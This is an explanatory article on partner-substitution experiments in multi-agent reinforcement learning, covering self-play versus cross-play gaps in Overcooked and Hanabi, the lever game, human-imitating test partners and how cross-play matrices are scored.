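# Replacing a partner in trained AI teams: what ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination experiments show about whose success it is

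## What it means to replace a partner, and why teams are tested this way

In a partner substitution experiment, the experimenter replaces one member of a working team and measures the team's performance again. The method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs ("agents") learn by trial and error to earn a reward together. Agents that learn together often reach high scores, but many of these teams do much worse, and some stop working altogether, as soon as one member has to work with an outside partner.

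In a typical experiment, reported in *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of cooks in a simulated kitchen. They ran the same training procedure ten times, and each run produced one pair. In a kitchen layout named Counter Circuit, cooks averaged 163 points with the partner from their own run and 59 with a partner from a different run. At 20 points a soup, that is roughly eight soups against three. Some mixed pairs did as well as the original pairs, many scored low, and some failed completely.

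Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) describe one such failure in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a kitchen with two pots, an agent that had practised only with itself used the top pot and ignored the other. It was then paired with a human player in the same kitchen, with its skills unchanged. When the human started to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for the human to deliver a soup from the top one.

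### Policies, training runs and scores

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. In these experiments it is usually a neural network that takes in observations and gives a probability for each possible action. The joint policy is the set of all members' policies. The members share one reward, so when the team delivers a soup, every cook receives the same 20 points, whoever carried it. The reward is shared so that nobody can gain at a partner's expense, but this means the score measures only the joint policy and not each cook's contribution.

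Write J(π₁, π₂) for the total reward that a pair earns on average when policy π₁ takes the first seat and policy π₂ the second. Training in self-play (SP) looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Suppose that run A ends with the policies A₁ and A₂, and run B with B₁ and B₂. Then:

- J(A₁, A₂) is the self-play score of run A, that is, the score of the intact team.
- J(A₁, B₂) is a cross-play (XP) score, the score after a substitution.

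Researchers average each score over many games and pairings and call the difference between the two averages the SP-XP gap. In Counter Circuit, the gap is 163 − 59 = 104 points.

Often the runs differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting point of training. The game, the learning method and the amount of practice stay the same, so if B₂ is a worse partner for A₁ than A₂ was, the cause is chance differences between the two runs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes this ordinary cross-play from a harsher swap, "inter-algorithm" cross-play, in which the new partner was trained by a different method.

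Such accidents matter because many tasks have several equally good but incompatible solutions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that have to swerve to avoid each other. They succeed if both swerve left or both swerve right, and each training run settles on one of the two at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. A habit like this is a convention, meaning that it works because the partner expects it and that another habit would have worked as well.

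Self-play does not have this problem in chess, Go or poker. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent assumes the best possible opponent and takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. Because it has prepared for the worst case, an unexpected move by the opponent can only help it, and when the human makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent takes the branch that pays 8 if the human does the right thing. This plan relies on the partner, so an unexpected move can ruin it, and when the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

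The test also has a practical motive. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, mention self-driving cars from different firms, which meet on the road without having practised together. They also treat cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people. If agents from two runs of one method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents built in some other way, let alone with humans. They regard a good cross-play score as necessary for success with human partners, but this leaves open whether it is enough.

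### Two standard tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Overcooked is a simplified version of a commercial video game that Carroll and colleagues built to study coordination. Two cooks on a grid put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it is facing. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. Games in the original experiments lasted 400 timesteps.

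The difficulty depends on the layout. The table lists the five original layouts, the demands Carroll and colleagues describe for each, and the average scores Gessler and colleagues later measured for ordinary self-play agents.

| Layout | What it demands | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Two cooks in a small space must not collide | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook should do the work that its side of the kitchen favours | 278 | 278 |
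| Coordination Ring | The cooks must travel round a loop without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them round it | 163 | 59 |

In Coordination Ring, players could form a convention about which way to move around the ring. Carroll and colleagues noticed that, for any given part of the task, self-play agents usually relied on players moving in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Human players had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses these layouts, reporting cross-play on all five and games with 73 human participants on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

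Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for learning agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, so the maximum is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own.

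On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or finishes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points in their games with people.

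Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. Good teams therefore make a hint convey more than its literal content. A player who hears that one card is red may conclude that it is ready to play, since the partner would hardly have used a token on it otherwise. Human players can often work this out from each other's intentions, but trained agents arrive at codes that nobody could guess. Hu and colleagues examined a pair of agents from different training runs in which the first named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and the second took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

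A mistake of that kind can lose the team a life, and agents score far lower with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. Bard and colleagues had earlier found that agents scoring 20 or more in self-play scored, in some cases, practically nothing with anyone else.

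### The lever game

Both games require a good deal of skill as well as agreement between players. Hu and colleagues isolate the problem of agreement in a one-move game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward; otherwise, they get nothing. The players have no shared names or numbers for the levers.

Suppose first that all ten levers give a reward of 1.0. A player can do no better than choose at random, and the chance that the other player picks the same lever is one in ten, so the expected reward is 0.1. Now suppose that one lever gives 0.9 and the other nine still give 1.0. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because two policies that learn together can always coordinate on a lever with a higher reward. They end up choosing the same 1.0 lever and get 1.0 every time.

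The random seed determines which of the nine levers an agent learns to choose. The nine are symmetric, so swapping any two changes neither the rules nor the rewards. Two independently trained agents therefore choose the same one with probability 9 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 1/9, which gives an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so two strangers who both look for a choice they can make without prior agreement will both choose it and earn 0.9.

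| | With the partner from its own run | With a self-play agent from another run | With an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that learned a 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent that pulls the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever reliably earns 0.9 with a stranger who reasons in the same way, but it earns nothing with one who learned by ordinary self-play, as the zero in the bottom row shows. Suppose a share p of strangers pull the 0.9 lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9p on average, and any 1.0 lever earns (1 − p)/9. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.11, so the 0.9 lever is the better bet when more than about one stranger in nine would choose it too.

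When a swap fails in this game, it makes no sense to ask which player was at fault, because each pulled a lever with the highest possible reward and would have succeeded with its old partner.

### Two problems with similar names

The lever game also separates two similar research problems. The older one is ad hoc teamwork. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that can collaborate with teammates it has never met. They had in mind rescue robots from different countries at one earthquake site, or a footballer who joins a pick-up game among strangers. In their partner-substitution test, the experimenter draws a team known to be competent, replaces a random member with the candidate and records the score, then does the same with a rival candidate, over many teams and tasks. The candidate with the higher total is the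 better ad hoc teammate. In their words, the test grades "fundamentally an individual agent".

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list the assumptions behind this problem. The newcomer has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand and cannot control how they behave. All of them pursue a common goal, though some may also have private aims. The newcomer may well adapt once play begins, for instance by working out what kind of teammate it has and changing its role.

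In zero-shot coordination, both partners are built to work with strangers. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who will each build an agent and cannot consult one another about the details. They ask which training method the designers should all use so that their agents succeed at first meeting, and propose other-play, which trains agents to choose the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent built for ad hoc teamwork among self-play partners instead learns a best response, the policy that scores highest with the partners it is given. Since those partners are spread over the 1.0 levers, the agent picks among them at random.

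Researchers disagree about how ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination relate. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all members have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because the partners have also prepared to work with strangers. Their distinction is more useful for interpreting substitution experiments, since the meaning of a low score depends on whether the newcomer was built to work with strangers or only with its own team.

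Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination also differ, though less strictly, in whether agents have time to adapt. Hu and colleagues' agents play a fixed policy from the first move, while ad hoc agents typically learn about their teammates during play. But a fixed policy can include a way of reaching agreement. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a guessing game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light, and the other must name the animal. "Light on" can mean either animal, and strangers can't settle which in a single round. Over ten rounds, they can try a code, see whether it works and keep it if it does.

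### Whose success the test measures

When a team's score falls after one partner is replaced, the earlier success could be explained in three ways. The 163 points in Counter Circuit may have belonged to the team as a whole, with either half worth little without the other. They may have come from the members individually, each a competent cook that would do as well with other partners. Or they may have come from a fit between these two members, whose shared habits a newcomer happens to lack.

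The results so far give some support to each of these readings. In Cramped Room, changing partners lowers the score by two points out of 259, about what one would expect if each cook were competent on its own. In the lever game, the loss comes entirely from a mismatch between partners. Counter Circuit is harder to interpret because some of its mixed pairs did as well as the intact teams. Another explanation to rule out is that a newcomer may lead its partner into situations that the partner never met in training. Researchers call this a lack of state coverage, and Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the original Overcooked to it.

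Ordinary self-play does not always fail the test. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that agents which each learned independently, with no special preparation for strangers, coped with new teammates in HeMAC, a benchmark for teams made up of different kinds of agents. Training with a rotating set of partners gave similar results. The title credits the individual agent with the success, which is a fair reading of results on HeMAC but would be a poor one for Hanabi. What the test shows therefore depends heavily on which task the experimenter picks and where the newcomer comes from.

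## Choosing the task and the replacement partner

Replacing a partner can reveal something about teamwork only if the task requires teamwork. Most Overcooked kitchens do not strictly require it, because one cook can fetch the onions, wait for the soup and serve it while the other does nothing, and both still receive the 20 points. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes tasks with required cooperation, in which every member must take part for the team to reach its goal, from tasks that one member could complete alone. In the second kind of task, an experimenter may remove a partner who contributed nothing and find no loss. A capable human may also cover for an idle agent and earn the pair a high score.

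### What the five kitchens demand

Cramped Room and Coordination Ring mainly test movement, since the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents always carried a finished soup out through the top right corner, even when a human was standing there and a path one move longer was open. People learned to keep the corner free. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) adds four kitchens, including Bottleneck, where the cooks must repeatedly use a corridor that only one of them can pass through at a time.

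Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit depend more on how the cooks divide the work, which *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) calls high-level coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soups. In Counter Circuit, passing an onion over the counter saves time only if the partner picks it up.

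Forced Coordination is the only one of the five layouts that requires cooperation. The partners cannot collide, so the whole difficulty is planning together what to hand over and when.

When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of human pairs, they discarded games that scored below roughly what one person can earn alone: 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit. (They also used a cutoff of 160 in Forced Coordination, where a lone cook would earn nothing.) These games lasted about 1,200 timesteps, three times the usual length, so the Counter Circuit cutoff comes to 60 points per 400 timesteps. The mixed pairs of Gessler and colleagues averaged 59 in that layout. The comparison is loose because people and trained agents work at different paces, and versions of Overcooked differ considerably in difficulty. Still,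 a pair that keeps a third of its score after a swap may no longer be coordinating at all.

Biswas and colleagues propose counting help directly. They describe each action by the facts that must hold before it and those that hold after it. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the earlier one creates a condition the later one needs, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The exchange counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup rather than just going back and forth. When they paired people, and models of people, with agents built to work with unfamiliar partners, the pairs often earned high rewards with few such exchanges.

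Needing a partner does not by itself make a team fragile. In Gessler and colleagues' results, mixed pairs kept 69 per cent of the intact teams' score in Forced Coordination, where a cook needs a partner, but only 36 per cent in Counter Circuit, where a cook could manage alone. The number of good ways to do the task also matters. If one lever in the lever game scored 1.0 and the other nine scored 0.5, every successful training run would find the 1.0 lever. Agents trained separately would then match perfectly, although none had learned to deal with a partner who acts differently.

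A swap is most informative if the members need each other and could work together in more than one way. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked with both features. Each cook can reach only some of the ingredients, so neither can complete a recipe alone. The team may serve any of several recipes, so the cooks also have to settle on the same one.

### The evaluation procedure of 2010

Stone and colleagues built the need for a working team into their test. They start with a domain D, from which the experimenter can draw tasks, and a pool A of possible teammates. A team B earns a score s(B, d) on task d, and s_min is the lowest expected score that they accept as competent. To compare two candidates, a₀ and a₁, the experimenter sets two totals to zero and repeats these steps:

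1. Draw a task d from the domain.
2. Draw at random a team B of at least two agents from the pool whose expected score on d is s_min or more.
3. Remove one member, again at random.
4. Put a₀ in the vacant place, run the task and add the score to a₀'s total.
5. Put a₁ in the same place with the same teammates, run the same task and add the score to a₁'s total.

The candidate with the higher total wins, but only for that domain and that pool of teammates. Both know in advance what kinds of task and teammate they may meet, but not which teammates they will get in a given round.

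Both candidates join the same teams for the same tasks, so over many rounds the difference between their totals reflects the candidates themselves. This makes the comparison between newcomers fair, but it leaves out how much the team lost. Suppose the intact team scores 200 on some task, but only 120 with a₀ and 110 with a₁. The experimenter records a₀'s 10-point advantage over a₁ but not the 80 points the team lost with a₀, because the intact team's score is used only to check that the team was competent. To find out whether the success belonged to the original team, the experimenter has to record that score as well.

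An agent also counts as competent if it belongs to some team that reaches the threshold on the task, so a cook that stands still beside an excellent partner qualifies. If the experimenter replaces that cook, any newcomer that keeps out of the way will seem a good teammate. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent may reach the threshold alone in some tasks, such as foraging, while others, such as pushing a heavy box, require a team.

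### Kinds of replacement partner

The result also depends on which agents are in the pool. In experiments with pairs, researchers usually keep the agent under study and vary its partner, and the question the experiment can answer depends on the kind of partner they choose.

| Replacement | What the experimenter can find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed of the same method | Whether the method leads to compatible habits each time | Both agents may share habits that outsiders lack |
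| An agent from another method | Whether the agent copes with habits formed in another way | The result depends on which methods the experimenter includes |
| A scripted agent | Whether the agent copes with one known way of playing | Somebody has to write new rules for every task |
| An agent that acts at random | How much the agent achieves without useful help | No competent partner behaves like this |
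| A model that imitates humans | Whether the agent fits recorded human play | The model may break down in situations missing from the recordings |
| A human | Whether the agent works with the people who took part | Tests cost a lot, and nobody can repeat them exactly |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, grade test partners by how easy they are to produce, how reproducible they are and how varied they are. They rate self-play agents as easy to produce for new tasks, but too similar to the partners that agents meet in training. Scripted agents are more varied but take a lot of work to produce. They also warn against comparing new methods only by pairing the resulting agents with one another, since an agent may happen to have trained with partners much like those in the test. They give their own partners the top mark on all three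 criteria, so the ratings are not independent.

Replacing a partner with one trained by the same method from another seed can be a mild or a severe test. The Hanabi agents described in the previous section, which averaged 2.52 points with one another, differed in network design as well as seed. Hu and colleagues also report on a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 points with partners that differed from it only in seed.

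### The same bot with people

Hu and colleagues used this second agent in their test with humans. They had picked it from the published models of an earlier project because it did well in cross-play. It scored 23.99 out of 25 when paired with itself, and only three points less with partners trained from other seeds. On that evidence, it looks like a robust partner.

They then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the self-play bot and one with a bot trained by other-play, the method that favours choices a stranger could also arrive at. The researchers varied the order and told the players nothing about either bot. Because some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, they used every deck twice, with a different person and a different bot each time.

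The self-play bot averaged 9.15 points with people, and the other-play bot averaged 15.75. The self-play bot's team lost all three lives in 85 per cent of these games, compared with 45 per cent for the other-play bot's team. The other-play bot scored higher than the self-play bot on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three, a result chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004).

Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, so both averages would have been lower. The self-play bot's team survived in three of 20 games, so its average could have been at most 3 × 25 / 20 = 3.75. The limit for the other-play bot, whose team survived in 11 games, would have been 13.75.

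With only 20 players from one club, the exact averages may not carry over to other people. The two bots also came from different training set-ups, so other-play was not the only difference between them. But the main result concerns only the self-play bot. Testing it only with agents trained from other seeds would have suggested that it could work with new partners, when tests with people suggested that its success was limited to agents of its own kind.

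### Selecting partners for the test

As a precaution, researchers often train an agent with one set of partners and test it with another. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) also enlarges the test set by relabelling the partners in it. In Hanabi, for example, swapping two colours turns a partner that hints "red" to mean "play your first card" into one that hints "blue" to mean the same thing. This takes almost no extra work, but it only produces relabelled copies of existing partners.

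Holding partners back does little good if the same process produced both sets. Wang and colleagues therefore make test partners with deliberately odd preferences. They give one player the normal reward r plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is 1 if the first event, such as putting an onion on a counter, has just happened and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ sets how much the player is rewarded or penalized for that event. The normal reward stays in the sum so that the player does not sabotage the task. The other player receives only the normal reward and learns to work with this partner, so its trained policy is an approximate best response to the partner.

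Wang and colleagues repeat this with many different weights and then choose a varied subset. They compare the partners' best responses rather than the partners' own behaviour, because two partners may look quite different and still call for the same response, and a test with both would measure one skill twice. They count how often each event occurs in a best response's play, treat the counts as a vector and put the dot products of all pairs of vectors into a matrix. The determinant of the matrix measures the variety of the set. For two vectors of length one whose dot product is c, it equals 1 − c², which is zero if the two responses are identical and one if they have nothing in common. Their sampling method favours subsets with a large determinant. They also add copies of the chosen partners saved during training, so that the test includes partners of different skill.

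Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained 24 candidate partners for each layout of a cooking game called Burrito, kept 12 that behaved differently and ran ten games with each. In their version, an agent sees only the 7 by 7 squares around itself. How much their new agent appeared to improve on its rivals depended on the layout. In the layout called Ring, it averaged 125.8 points, against 77.3 for the best of six rivals. In the layout that forces the cooks to cooperate, it averaged 25.4 against 24.0, with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3, so the test could not show which was better.

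Yang and colleagues then had 66 people play with their agent and two of its rivals in random order. The participants earned the most with the new agent and ranked it first most often. Unlike in Hu and colleagues' test, switching from artificial to human partners did not change the conclusion.

### Partners that imitate humans

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use models that imitate people instead. Carroll and colleagues recorded games played by pairs of people recruited online and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the games randomly in half and trained a separate model on each half by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what the person did in each situation. They used one model, BC, as a practice partner for agents in training and reserved the other, H_Proxy, for the test.

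The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. They also trained five versions of each model and picked by hand a pair in which H_Proxy, the test partner, scored slightly higher than BC, the practice partner, because a real human would probably also be somewhat more capable than the practice partner.

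When paired with themselves, most clones did about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. This is a serious limitation, because a good joint plan matters most in those two kitchens. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* reports cloned cooks that spent most of their time on one spot. An agent's failure with a partner like that is weak evidence about whether it could work with a person.

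With H_Proxy, self-play agents scored far below their intact teams and often no higher than BC did in their place. To rule out that H_Proxy was too weak a partner for any agent to score well with, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with H_Proxy itself. It scored much higher, so the self-play agents had fallen well short of what was possible with this partner. An agent trained with BC came closer to that score.

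Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with BC beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. The pattern was the same as with H_Proxy, but weaker. The researchers suspect that people narrowed the difference by learning the self-play agents' habits during the game, as they did with the blocked corner in Cramped Room. H_Proxy cannot learn, so a test with it may exaggerate how badly a team would do with a human replacement.

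Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger imitations for Hanabi. They had 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Clones trained on these games played well in familiar situations and went to pieces elsewhere: in the three-player game, teams of clones scored zero about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore let the clones practise in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Training minimised

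(1 − λ) × L + λ × D

where L is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the original clone's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, decides how much human likeness counts against points. After this, three-player teams scored zero in fewer than one game in 200.

To check that the improved agents, called human proxies, still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict human moves in games they had not seen. The two-player proxies predicted the move correctly 63 per cent of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people do. The researchers left testing the proxies in games with people for future work. The players in the recordings followed the "H-group" conventions,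 a set of strategies that the site's users learn and combine. A high score with the proxies therefore shows that an agent fits this community's way of playing, but members of a board game club might play quite differently.

The challenge has unusual safeguards against training for the test. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and have released only 3,079 of the games. Entrants must register before the evaluation and then receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The table gives average scores with the proxies under the published rules, and medians in brackets.

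| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, a zero-shot coordination method without human data | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play, trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone of the released games, improved in self-play | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
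| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, with the conventions in its prompt | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Human proxies with one another | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

The best two-player agent used no human data, so copying people is evidently not the only way to become a good partner for a human-like player. With so few human games released, it may not be the best way either. Other-play scored 19 or more in half of its games but averaged only 13.91 because it did very badly in many of the others. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, so its scores are less certain. Even so, the ranking changes with team size, as this language model comes near the bottom with one proxy partner and at the top in the three-player game.

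### Swapping seats

The position a substitute takes over in the team may also matter as much as the choice of partner. Carroll and colleagues ran their tests with H_Proxy twice, swapping the two cooks' starting positions the second time. The swap made the most difference in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the cooks have different jobs.

In one of the two arrangements of Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent scored higher with H_Proxy than with its own training partner. Carroll and colleagues think H_Proxy's job was hard to learn by trial and error, so a model that imitated a human did it better than the agent trained through self-play. An experimenter who had tried only this arrangement would have concluded that replacing the training partner does not lower the team's score.

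Hammond and colleagues avoid the problem by placing the newcomer in every seat in turn and averaging. With a newcomer N and a three-member team T, the score is

⅓ × [J(N, T₂, T₃) + J(T₁, N, T₃) + J(T₁, T₂, N)]

where J is again the average reward of the team in brackets. The average is fair to the newcomer, but it can conceal a seat that nobody else can fill. If the three scores are 20, 20 and 2, it comes to 14, the same as for a newcomer who does moderately well everywhere. For the question of whose success it was, the separate scores are more useful.

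### Teams of more than two

In a pair, replacing one member is the same as replacing all but one. The experimenter can choose how many members of a larger team to replace, and that choice changes what the experiment tests.

Suppose two five-member teams, A and B, come from separate training runs. If one member of B joins four members of A, most of the team still shares A's habits. The newcomer has to adapt, and the other four may be able to compensate for its mistakes. If four members of B join one member of A, the experimenter has replaced four members of A but only one of B. The remaining member of A is now the newcomer among four agents that trained together. Stone and colleagues' procedure likewise places a substitute in an otherwise intact team.

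Replacing all but one team member is a much harsher test if the replacements are also strangers to one another, because no shared habits remain in the team. Mirsky and colleagues include both cases in ad hoc teamwork, since the newcomer's teammates may or may not know one another. They mention the RoboCup Drop-in Challenge, which let researchers try this with soccer-playing robots. In what they call open environments, the number of teammates can change during play.

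Wang and colleagues define zero-shot coordination to include every degree of replacement. In a team of n, unfamiliar partners fill between 1 and n − 1 places, and copies of the agent under test fill the rest. They average over all combinations with equal weight. With ten possible partners and a team of four, there are 10 ways to fill one place, 100 ways to fill two and 1,000 ways to fill three, if the same partner may appear more than once. About 90 per cent of the weight thus falls on teams with a single copy of the tested agent. An agent could do very badly when one stranger joins three of its copies, with little effect on the average. Separate scores for one, two and three replacements would reveal this weakness.

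Dizdarević and colleagues' three-player results show how much replacing one player can matter. They formed teams from two copies of one agent and one copy of another. All-clone teams scored zero in well over half of games, so their median score was zero. When a human proxy replaced one of the three clones, the median rose to 17 or more in every combination, although the average stayed well below that because many games still ended at zero. The two remaining clones were as brittle as before, but with one sturdier partner they were good enough to win most of the available points in a typical game.

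## Scoring a substitution

The score from a single swap may depend on which agents were paired. Researchers therefore usually test every pairing of the agents they have trained and report the scores in a cross-play matrix.

### The cross-play matrix

Suppose an experimenter trains S pairs of agents in separate runs. The matrix has a row and a column for each run. Its cell Jᵢⱼ holds the average score when run i supplies the agent in the first seat and run j the agent in the second. The intact teams lie on the diagonal, where i = j, and every other cell is a substitution. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the two averages whose difference is the SP-XP gap:

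- SP = (J₁₁ + J₂₂ + … + J_SS) / S, the mean of the diagonal cells
- XP = the sum of all Jᵢⱼ with i ≠ j, divided by S(S − 1), the mean of the off-diagonal cells

Any two runs, A and B, fill two off-diagonal cells, because either run can supply the agent in the first seat. The cross-play score for the two runs is the average of both orders:

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

With larger teams, the experimenter has to decide how many strangers to put together. For a newcomer N in a team T of n members, the seat-by-seat average of Hammond and colleagues is

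(1/n) × [J(N₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + J(T₁, N₂, …, Tₙ) + … + J(T₁, T₂, …, Nₙ)]

and the average loss is the intact team's score, J(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ), minus this figure. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a harsher definition, in which all n members come from different runs. The score is then the average over every way of assigning the n runs to the n seats. A team of three has six such line-ups, and none of them contains two agents that trained together. For pairs, both definitions reduce to the formula for A and B above, but in a larger team they can give very different results, so a reported "cross-play score" means little until one knows how many members were strangers.

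### Twelve Hanabi agents

Hu and colleagues trained the twelve Hanabi agents introduced earlier with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time one of the strongest self-play methods for the game. Their matrix has 144 cells, each the average score over 10,000 games. The 12 diagonal cells average 23.97 and the other 132 average 2.52, a gap of 21.45 points. Only 24 of the 132 mixed pairings pair agents with the same network design, so the gap mostly reflects pairs that differed in more than their seed.

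The cross-play mean averages more than a million games, so luck with the cards hardly affects it. The uncertainty comes from the small number of agents. Each agent appears in 22 of the 132 cells, 11 times in each seat, so a single bad training run affects a sixth of the cells.

For this reason, the mean without the worst agent is also useful. Hu and colleagues report that it is 3.02 for SAD. Together, the two averages imply that the excluded agent scored almost nothing with any partner, but the remaining eleven also did very badly with one another.

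Results differed for a variant of SAD whose agents also learned to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. They averaged 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 in cross-play. This drop of more than six points overstates the typical loss, because one of the twelve agents averaged only about half a point with the others. Without that agent, the cross-play mean is 21.09, about three points below self-play. Excluding the worst agent makes any method look better, so the second average is useful only alongside the first.

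A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also mislead. Hu and colleagues trained agents in stages, starting with a partner that acted at random. Agents from the first stage averaged 1.04 points in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. They lost nothing when they changed partners because they had hardly learned to play. To avoid this, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* discards implementations with low self-play scores before it tests cross-play. This makes the gap easier to interpret, but readers also need to know how many implementations were discarded.

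### Two matrices with the same gap

In this invented example, agents W, X, Y and Z come from separate runs, and each scores 200 with its own partner. In the first matrix, every mixed pair scores 66.7.

| First seat | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 200 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| X | 66.7 | 200 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Y | 66.7 | 66.7 | 200 | 66.7 |
| Z | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 200 |

In the second, W and X work perfectly together, as do Y and Z, but any other mixed pair scores nothing.

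| First seat | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In the second matrix, four of the twelve off-diagonal cells are 200 and the other eight are zero, so their mean is 800 / 12 = 66.7. Both matrices therefore have the same self-play mean and cross-play mean, with a gap of 133.3 between them.

The two matrices describe quite different agents. In the first, a team always loses two thirds of its score when a partner is replaced. Each agent may have habits that no other agent shares, or each may be able to do a third of the work whoever its partner is. In the second, a swap leaves the score unchanged one time in three and otherwise lowers it to zero. These agents follow two conventions, and each does well with any partner that shares its convention, so its success does not depend on the particular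 partner it trained with, though it might in the first case. The standard deviation of the off-diagonal cells, which is zero in the first matrix and 94 in the second, is enough to tell the two apart.

With more agents, groups are harder to spot by eye. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* finds them by computing a similarity for each pair of runs:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

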